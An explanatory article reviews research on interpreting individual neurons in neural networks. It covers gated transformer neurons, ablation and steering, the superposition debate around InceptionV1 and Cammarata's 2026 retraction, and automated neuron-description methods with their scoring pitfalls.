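# Are interpretations of single neurons useful for debugging, steering and making AI systems safe?

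## What a single neuron does and what it means to interpret one

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody writes down what they are for. A neuron is the smallest part of a network with its own output. It takes in many numbers and produces one, called its activation. Researchers have long tried to explain networks neuron by neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined the neurons of early text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

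Suppose someone claims that a neuron in a language model detects insults. An engineer might want to raise an alarm whenever the neuron fires, delete it to make the model more polite, or conclude that no insult is coming when it doesn't fire. These uses need different evidence. The claim alone supports only the alarm, and only if the neuron doesn't fire on anything else.

### From input to activation to output

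Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately and contains the neurons.

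Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the type of neuron found in recent models such as Llama and OLMo. Each neuron has a gate vector, an input vector (often called "up") and an output vector, all fixed once training ends. Write x for the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step. The neuron then does the following:

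1. It takes the dot product gate · x, which is large when x points the same way as the gate vector.
2. It passes the result through a function called SiLU, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Large positive numbers come out almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero.
3. It multiplies by a second dot product, up · x. The product is the activation:

 activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

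4. It multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream:

 new residual stream = old residual stream + activation × output vector

If gate · x is 3 and up · x is 2, SiLU gives about 2.86, so the activation is about 2.86 × 2 = 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 copies of its output vector. If up · x is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. If gate · x is −3 and up · x is 2, SiLU gives −0.14 and the activation is only about −0.3, so the neuron has little effect. Gerstner and Schütze stress the change of sign because it lets one neuron push the model in opposite directions in different contexts, which a description such as "fires on insults" doesn't capture.

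The block's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) follows an older interpretation of this sum as a memory, in which the activation acts as a key and the output vector is the stored value that the key retrieves. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies the same sum beyond text, to analyse neurons in models of protein sequences.

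*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea of a privileged basis to explain why one might study neurons rather than other directions in the same space. In the residual stream, one could rotate all the coordinates and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the model's output, so no single coordinate has special standing. Inside the MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the output. This makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means, though there may not be a simple answer.

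### Firing, writing and dependence

An interpretation of a neuron can be a claim about what makes it fire, what it writes into the residual stream, or whether the model's behaviour depends on it. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The usual way to test a claim about when a neuron fires is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages with the highest activations. If these passages are all insults, that shows only that very strong activations come with insults. Moderate activations may come with other text, and the neuron may miss most insults. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. In their example, the activation should be large on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing it should shift the model towards or away from blue-related output. For a gated neuron, one should also look at the most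 negative activations, which may come from quite different text.

Testing a claim about what a neuron writes doesn't require running the model, because the neuron's output vector is fixed. At the end of the network, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Multiplying the neuron's output vector by the same matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. This method works best for late layers, because an early neuron's output also affects many later layers, and that effect may matter more than its direct effect on the scores.

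A neuron's output can be the opposite of what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between neurons' input and output vectors in 12 models. Some neurons add more of the direction they detect ("enrichment"), some remove it ("depletion"), and others write something related, such as Dublin when they detect Ireland. If two neurons respond when the model is leaning towards "review" as the next word, an enrichment neuron strengthens that prediction and a depletion neuron weakens it, yet the passages that activate them most could look the same. Enrichment neurons dominated the early-middle layers of all 12 models, while later layers tended more towards depletion. So a late-layer neuron that fires on insults could be helping to stop the model from insulting people, in which case deleting it would make the model ruder.

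Testing whether a model's output depends on a neuron requires an intervention. Ablation means replacing the neuron's activation and observing how the output changes. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this may put the model into a state unlike any it normally enters. Their main experiments use mean ablation, which replaces the activation with the neuron's average over a dataset. If a neuron averages 0.4 and reaches 5.7 on some sentence, mean ablation subtracts 5.3 times its output vector and leaves its average contribution in place.

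Steering means setting a neuron's activation to a chosen value, often a high one, while the model runs. Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on the neuron, while steering tests whether changing its activation is enough to change the behaviour. If ablation changes nothing, the neuron may still matter, because other parts of the network may have compensated for its loss. If steering works only at activations far above any that occur on real text, it shows what the neuron's output vector can do at those values, which may have little to do with how the model ordinarily produces the behaviour.

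An engineer with good evidence of when a neuron fires may be justified in using it as a monitor. Before editing the neuron, they need evidence that the model's output depends on it for the inputs that matter. Barez and colleagues warn that even locating a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not guarantee reliable control, and that an intervention that works on one task may fail in another setting or model.

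### Concepts spread over many neurons

All of this assumes that a neuron is the right place to look for a concept. Doubts about that predate modern AI. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted local representations, in which each thing has its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many things.

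Hinton and colleagues preferred distributed representations partly because they help a network generalize. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the new fact automatically carries over in part to gorillas, which doesn't happen if each animal has a separate unit. But distributed representations are harder to interpret, because every connection helps store many patterns and no memory is stored in a single place. Hinton and colleagues granted that it is easier to think one understands a network wired by hand with local units, but wrote that "this understanding can often be illusory" when the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

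Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, wrote a chapter on interpreting such models for the same collection, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Arora and colleagues cite it for the view that the high-level concepts in a network's computation need not correspond to single neurons. *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987) again treats concepts as patterns over many units, each representing something finer-grained than a concept.

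Spreading a concept across several neurons need not cause much trouble by itself. Two concepts can share two neurons at right angles, say at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and anyone who knows the two directions can recover both concepts perfectly. The harder case is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks that do this. For three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions, the best arrangement has the directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

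Suppose two neurons represent insults as (1, 0), recipes as (−0.5, 0.87) and football as (−0.5, −0.87), where each pair gives the activations of neuron 1 and neuron 2. The dot product of the current activations with a concept's direction gives the read-back for that concept. When only insults are present, the activations are (1, 0), so the read-back is 1 for insults but −0.5 for both recipes and football, which should be 0. This error is the interference. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, then removes it.

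| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read-back: insults, recipes, football | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Recipes | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Insults and recipes | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two neurons can represent three concepts without loss if only one concept is present at a time. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only when concepts are rare. If each concept is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 1% of the inputs that contain any concept contain more than one. If each is present in 50% of inputs, more than half do.

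Neuron 1 is part of the patterns for insults, recipes and football, but its highest activations all come from insults, so a researcher would label it an insult neuron. Ablation seems to support that label, because setting neuron 1 to zero removes every trace of an insult. But it also cuts recipes and football to about three quarters of their strength, because both patterns include −0.5 on neuron 1. Steering distorts recipes more, since holding neuron 1 at 1 while the input is a recipe lowers the read-back for recipes from 1 to about 0.25. Neuron 2 has no plausible single label, because it is strongly positive for recipes, strongly negative for football and zero for insults. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

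The toy model makes the neuron-by-neuron approach look better than it should in one respect. Its ReLU acts on the read-back and not on the two hidden numbers, so those two have no privileged basis. The triangle could just as well sit at another angle, where even neuron 1 would have no obvious label. But the toy model also makes the approach look worse than it should by exaggerating interference. A wide layer has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, with far less interference than the −0.5 here. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

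### Sparse autoencoders and probes

If concepts are directions that cut across neurons, researchers can look for those directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from those items. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength of the active items, which pushes most items to zero on any given input. Each item is called a feature, and researchers label features much as they label neurons, from the text that activates them. In the triangle example, a successful SAE would find three features where the model has two neurons. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect only one property, chosen in advance, such as whether a statement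 is true.

Probes and SAEs have drawbacks that neurons don't. A probe needs labelled examples, and its success shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it. An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so some of the computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. Its features can also split into narrower ones or absorb one another. Both methods still require interventions. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, point out that SAEs need the same resource-intensive causal checks as the neuron studies before them, and that probes drew similar criticism for years.

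### The case for neurons and the case against

In the dispute over single units, a "single unit" is one of the model's own neurons, a number the model computes in its normal operation. An SAE feature is not a single unit in this sense, although it also has one activation and one label.

Neuron-level work can be defended without claiming that every neuron has one clean meaning. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, accept that concepts need not align with neurons but argue that small sets of neurons can still account for particular behaviours. They report that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, makes a verb agree with its subject. Neurons are also already part of the model, so using them introduces no error from reconstructing its activations, and an explanation in terms of them describes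 the actual computation rather than an approximation to it.

Critics reply that a true statement about a neuron can still be a poor guide to the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe report the long-standing objection that a large, complex model does not reduce to the sum of its parts. They add that concepts can combine nonlinearly, which makes them hard to isolate in any unit. On this view, partly right labels, like the one on neuron 1, are more dangerous than plainly wrong ones, because they pass the first tests and lead people to make edits that damage the model's handling of recipes and football. How often that happens in a real model depends on how much a few neurons contribute to a behaviour and what else those neurons do.

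## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Much of the worry about mixed neurons goes back to InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. Each neuron produces an activation at every position in the photograph, so one wheel detector can find a wheel anywhere. Otherwise these neurons are simpler than the gated ones in recent language models, because each passes a weighted sum of activations from the layer below through a ReLU.

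*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes what a team at OpenAI learned from thousands of hours studying InceptionV1. Most of the findings were encouraging. The team could see how the network built circles out of curves, and dog heads out of eyes, snouts and fur. One of their tools collects the photographs that activate a neuron most. Another, feature visualization, repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the neuron's activation, until the image shows what drives it. But the team could not make sense of some neurons with either tool.

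### A neuron with three jobs, and a car among the dogs

Neuron 55 of layer 4e (4e:55) responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that these had something in common, because the visualizations showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They saw such neurons as a serious obstacle to tracing how a network works. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can study separately.

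Observing that a neuron responds to unrelated things doesn't explain why it does. Superposition is one possible explanation, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating it with the observation itself. The neuron might also seem to respond to unrelated things because training went badly, or because the researcher hasn't spotted what its inputs share.

The evidence for superposition in particular came from a circuit. In layer 4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Its strongest connections to the next layer spread over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs, rather than leading to another car detector as one would expect. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, because the network already had a neuron dedicated to cars before it mixed them with dogs. They proposed that this saves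 neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, they can share neurons, and a later layer can still tell them apart.

For this explanation to hold, the car neuron has to write a pattern across the dog neurons, and some later neuron has to have the right weights to read that pattern back as "car". Connections from the car neuron into the dog neurons establish only the first of these.

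### What the toy models added

*Zoom In* had a suggestive circuit but no demonstration that a network would ever learn to store concepts this way. Elhage and colleagues supplied one. The triangle of insults, recipes and football in the previous section is a small case of their set-up. A vector x lists how strongly each of n concepts is present. The model squeezes it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

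 hidden numbers: h = Wx

 reconstruction: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the model assigns to one concept. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on important concepts. The bias b can be slightly negative. If interference produces a false reading of 0.1, a bias of −0.1 removes it but also lowers a true reading of 1 to 0.9.

In one experiment, a model had five dimensions in which to represent 20 concepts of declining importance. When every concept was always present, the model gave each of the five most important ones its own dimension and ignored the other 15. As the concepts became rarer, it began to store extra ones, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more crowded arrangements. Superposition in this experiment therefore required rare concepts as well as a shortage of dimensions.

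As in the triangle example, these hidden numbers aren't neurons in the strict sense, so Elhage and colleagues trained another model, with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, to compute the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each input needs two neurons, so the model's 40 neurons could serve only 20 of its 100 inputs without sharing. When the inputs were common, each neuron responded to only one. When they were rare enough, the model handled more inputs than it had neurons, and many of its neurons gave a large weight to one input and small weights to others. The strongest activations of such a neuron would nearly all come from its main input, while its weaker activations would come from a mixture of inputs.

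These results show that ordinary training can produce superposition and that rarity encourages it, but they can't show how much superposition a real network contains. The researchers wrote the list of concepts themselves, and nobody has such a list for a real network. In the basic experiments, the concepts were also independent of one another, so none resembled any other. A real network without room for every concept could merge sedans and taxis into one "car" neuron, but a network trained on unrelated inputs can only drop a concept or overlap it with an unrelated one.

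Elhage and colleagues said their best check on the toy models was whether the predictions matched what researchers had observed in polysemantic neurons. That is reasonable, but it makes support for the toy models depend on the observations they were meant to explain. If people had misread neurons like 4e:55, the toy models would lose much of that support.

A later paper, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, re-examined a toy model with 50 neurons that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions. The model's advantage came from an accidental mixing of inputs through the residual stream, and disappeared when the researchers removed it. Others have since trained a version that does share neurons. But if people can misdiagnose superposition in a network of 50 neurons whose task they designed, one circuit in InceptionV1 is weak support for a general theory.

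The other concern is the assumption that concepts are directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending only on how strongly Hewitt applied it. In the toy models, a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept. Hewitt's result doesn't refute superposition, but a theory about how directions overlap is incomplete if a vector's meaning can change with its length.

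Many researchers nonetheless treated superposition as established. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) presents it as the way networks achieve their performance and goes straight to measuring it. The field's investment in sparse autoencoders rests largely on the same belief, since there is little reason to train a second model to separate features unless neurons mix them.

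### Cammarata takes it back

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew that paper's account of superposition. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that the famous examples were errors and that networks don't combine unrelated concepts.

The argument against the car circuit is that no later neuron picks the car pattern out of the dog neurons. In Cammarata's words, "nothing reads that combination", so the network isn't using the pattern to store information about cars. Cammarata adds that the pair never found another such circuit, and knows of nobody who has published one.

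*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, summarises the essay's explanation of the dog neurons. Goodfire's team traced gradients and ablated connections, and concluded that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. Dogs in ImageNet often do, and so do cars photographed from the front. The signal feeds both the car-classifying and the dog-classifying parts of the network. On this reading, the car classifier uses the neurons as evidence that something faces forward rather than as a code for "car".

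According to 高, Cammarata now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. Fox faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels reduce its activation. The old visualizations showed whiskers because the algorithm that made them maximised activation, and adding fur and whiskers was an easy way to do that in a network trained on so many cats and dogs. The newer visualizations constrain the search to follow the activations of real photographs.

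Almost no neurons in the late layers of InceptionV1 had looked interpretable. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made those layers overflow, and weak tools, which made them look even less interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, where larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

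Cammarata calls what remains recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and develops offshoots, which may develop offshoots of their own. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic, but following it through training would show how one led to the other.

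If the essay's V-shape account is right, an engineer can predict that the neuron will also respond to foxes and flames. Under arbitrary packing, knowing that it responds to cats would not help an engineer predict what else it responds to. Even under the V-shape account, deleting the neuron could still harm the handling of both cats and cars, because a coherent job can have side effects as wide as an incoherent one, but the engineer would know which inputs to check for damage.

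### How loose is "related"?

The worry is that recursive generalization can explain anything. In 高's illustration, a neuron responds first to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things and round things, then to dogs standing in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step is plausible, but three or four plausible steps will connect almost any two concepts, and a researcher who already knows both concepts will usually find a path between them. An explanation that someone invents after looking at the images that activate the neuron most is therefore weak evidence.

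The history of 4e:55 should make anyone cautious. In 2020 its interpreters were sure that nothing connected the cats and the cars, but one of them is now sure that something does. The V-shape account also needs to explain the furry legs in the original description.

The claim would be harder to satisfy if it had to predict the order in which features appear during training. Recursive generalization predicts that "iy" appears before "diy" and "diy" before the full phrase, while arbitrary packing predicts no particular order. Cammarata reports watching neurons grow during training and finding the pattern everywhere, which is stronger evidence than any single example. A description should also predict responses to new inputs. *Zoom In* tested its curve detectors well, using artificial curves at many angles to see when the neurons fired, and even replacing their weights with handwritten ones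 that behaved much like the originals. An equivalent test for 4e:55 would use plain drawings of Vs and circles, along with round-faced cats and sharp-nosed cars to separate shape from subject.

Researchers can also study what a neuron does instead of what activates it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concede that whether a neuron is monosemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. They therefore classify neurons by their role in circuits, and they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

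In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

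This is a firmer standard than thematic relatedness, because the output vector is fixed and anyone can inspect it. But a neuron that meets it can still serve unrelated topics at different times. An engineer who deletes the "John" neuron to suppress talk of password cracking may damage an answer about the Bible. So although the neuron has one clear role in the computation, someone who wants to remove one piece of knowledge faces much the same problem as with the cat-and-car neuron.

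The absolute-value model predicted neurons that seem to respond to one thing when strongly active and to a mixture when weakly active. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons counted as having one job depends on how far into the weak activations one looks, but says that including weaker ones mostly adds related things. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. If this pattern holds generally, it is evidence against arbitrary packing. But the strongest activations alone can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect those to look like responses to one thing.

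### From photographs to language

Even if the retrained image network is as clean as Cammarata found it, it was never under much pressure to pack concepts together. InceptionV1 has about a thousand neurons in its last layer and a thousand categories to distinguish. A language model has to represent a vast number of people, places and events, most of which rarely come up. Elhage and colleagues used themselves as an example, since language models have information about several of them even though they presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. The toy models predict that large numbers of rare concepts will produce superposition.

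Cammarata did test a network under pressure. According to 高, Cammarata cut layer 3b, the early layer that contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All 10 neurons were interpretable, and one covered curves and rings that had previously taken ten detectors at different angles. This is striking, but it doesn't clearly contradict superposition theory, because curves and circles occur in nearly every photograph and the toy models predict no superposition for common concepts. The 300-fold range of network sizes is a better test, because a particular kind of car is fairly rare, and there too Cammarata found broader categories and no arbitrary mixtures. But kinds of car resemble one another, and it's less obvious what broader category a model would use for two obscure people with the same surname.

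*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones. It also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. If those detectors are real, a list of neurons is incomplete even for the best-understood part of the best-understood network. Cammarata, however, reports a finding that features from sparse autoencoders respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that the supposed hidden concepts may be products of the tool. The two results could both be true, since a method can recover some missing curve detectors and still produce many features that are too broad.

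The people who built the retrained InceptionV1 also judged for themselves which of its neurons were "easily interpretable". A controlled experiment with human participants would be more persuasive. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports such an experiment on nine vision models, which found that scale alone did not make them more interpretable.

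Cammarata's essay covers language models as well as images, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) in a 32-billion-parameter language model have one main job. A critical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), uses "clean" in a different sense, based on how many neurons matter at once. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged, compared with 14,000 for the smallest. Needing so many neurons makes it hard to read a whole computation by eye, but it doesn't show that unrelated concepts share a neuron, which superposition was supposed to explain.

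### Crowded stream, clean neurons

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linda Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical transformer compresses concepts in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. If so, a model could use superposition and still have interpretable MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

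Part of the reasoning is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token, while the 32 layers contain 458,752 neurons that all write into it. That is 112 neurons for each dimension, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. By a rough calculation, superposition in the stream alone might be tolerable. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 other concepts are present at full strength, their errors partly cancel and add up to about 0.016 × √100 = 0.16, which is too small to trigger a neuron that fires only above 0.5. But if concepts shared neurons as well, some neurons would fire for the wrong concept and write a full-strength error into the stream,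 where every later layer would read it. A model could use some of its capacity to correct such errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile.

The remaining reason is that VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents, found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the neurons were performing many more separate computations than there are neurons, we would expect VPD to find more subcomponents than neurons. But VPD might miss computations that are rarely used, and superposition should be most common among those.

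Language models appear to know more facts than they have neurons, but this is a weaker objection to Linsefors's position than it sounds, because each neuron has many weights. In a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, each gated neuron has three vectors of that length, or 12,288 weights. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs MLP blocks that store facts without any training, and the number of parameters they need for F facts grows as F log F, which is the theoretical optimum. So the number of weights limits how many facts a model can store. But a Hebbian memory stores each item by adjusting many connections at once, so this answers the objection only if each fact doesn't need its own neuron. The neurons might have clear meanings while a fact such as someone's birthplace depends on dozens of them.

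Linsefors's proposal would also leave the connections between neurons hard to read. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) still builds on superposition and studies connections that exist only because directions overlap. It describes these connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to explaining the whole model. A neuron that adds information about recipes to the residual stream and a later neuron that detects football there may have a small connection only because their directions overlap. Someone could then have a correct label for every neuron and still be unable to tell from the weights alone which neurons influence each other in practice.

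## Describing every neuron in a language model

*Zoom In* drew on thousands of hours spent studying one image classifier. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, far too many to study that way. To search a model for the neurons involved in some behaviour, researchers first need a short description of each one, and at this scale another language model has to write them. Language models will write a plausible description of almost anything, so the difficult part is checking whether it is true. Since 2023, estimates of the share of neurons that people can interpret have risen from about 2% to about 90%, partly because researchers have changed how they check.

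### Explain, simulate, compare

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) set a pattern that much later work follows. Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started the project. For every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the team did three things:

1. They gave GPT-4 passages that activated the neuron strongly and asked for a short description. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
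2. They gave GPT-4 the description without the real activations, and had it predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a passage, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron fires at 10 on an insult and at 5 on a football score. Here is how three descriptions of it would do on five tokens:

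| | Complaint | Filler | Insult | Filler | Football score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | |
| Predicted from "insults" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Predicted from "negative remarks" | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Right tokens, a fifth of the size | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The first description leaves out the neuron's second use but scores 0.88. The last one scores a perfect 1 even though it gets every size wrong, because correlation ignores scale.

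Most descriptions scored poorly even by this forgiving measure. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The average score was 0.151, so the predictions accounted for about 2% of the variation in the real activations. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

A low score can mean that the neuron has many uses, that it responds to something people have no word for, or that GPT-4 described it badly. The 1.7% partly reflects how well GPT-4 describes neurons, since OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote, and that asking it to come up with counterexamples and revise its descriptions could raise the scores.

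Even a high score reflects only which text makes a neuron fire, not what the neuron does in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could be helping the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. The score would be the same in both cases, but deleting the neuron would harm the model in different ways.

### A median score of zero

Later that year, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did much to turn the field away from neurons. The team, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer language model with only 512 neurons. One of these responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to web servers. A human annotator rated neurons and SAE features on a scale that, according to Cammarata, went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis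 about it, while the median feature scored 12.

Bricken and colleagues used a harder test than OpenAI's. They drew examples from the whole range of activations, while OpenAI had mixed the strongest examples with random text. They pointed out that for a unit that rarely fires, OpenAI's mixture mainly tests whether a description is good enough to tell a large activation from zero. They also asked Anthropic's model Claude to predict which tokens each unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

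The comparison with features was fair, but the model was not representative of large ones. Bricken and colleagues argue that a network with too few neurons should mix unrelated things in one neuron, even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each always followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts the next token perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens in the other contexts. Its loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is then ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model guesses between two tokens in every context, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings. A model with 512 neurons for all of English, Korean, code and web traffic is much closer to this situation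 than one with hundreds of thousands.

### One neuron, two datasets

Scoring on strong activations has another weakness. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, changed depending on which dataset they searched for its strongest activations.

Suppose a neuron fires at 9 on song titles and at 7 on the names of battles. Its strongest passages would all be song titles in a collection of music reviews, and all battles in a collection of history books. Each description would look consistent and score well on fresh text from its own collection, so the researcher couldn't tell from either score that the description was incomplete. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in the Anthropic Fellows Program, list this problem among the reasons why researchers gave up on neurons.

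Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether descriptions of neurons contain errors and whether changing a neuron affects the behaviour one would expect from its description. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites that work for the conclusion that automatic descriptions are often imprecise. An imprecise description, such as "negative remarks" in the table above, covers text that does not activate the neuron.

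A more basic check is to run the same procedure on a network with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods give plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, a false positive produced by the standard statistics of the time. Bricken and colleagues checked their features by running their method on a model with shuffled weights. They still found features for single words such as "file" and "span", but could make little sense of the others. A unit's response to a single word is therefore poor evidence that training gave it a role, so this control matters most for the labels that look simplest.

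### Five cents a neuron

Choi and colleagues, at Transluce, separately described the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the mid-sized open model from earlier sections. One neuron had positive activations for the east coast and the eastern Sierra, and negative activations for Portland and Puget Sound.

The main improvement was to generate many candidate descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Someone who had seen only the first description would have called the neuron uninterpretable. With 25 candidates per description and a small model trained to score them, describing every neuron cost about $21,000, or just under five cents a neuron.

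On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert. This is a real improvement on the earlier 0.151, though the models and datasets differ. The lead over the expert is less convincing, because the expert, one of the paper's authors, wrote about three descriptions per neuron while the automatic method made 25 attempts, and the scoring model had been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a scoring model that had no such training, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. Even a score of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation in activations unexplained.

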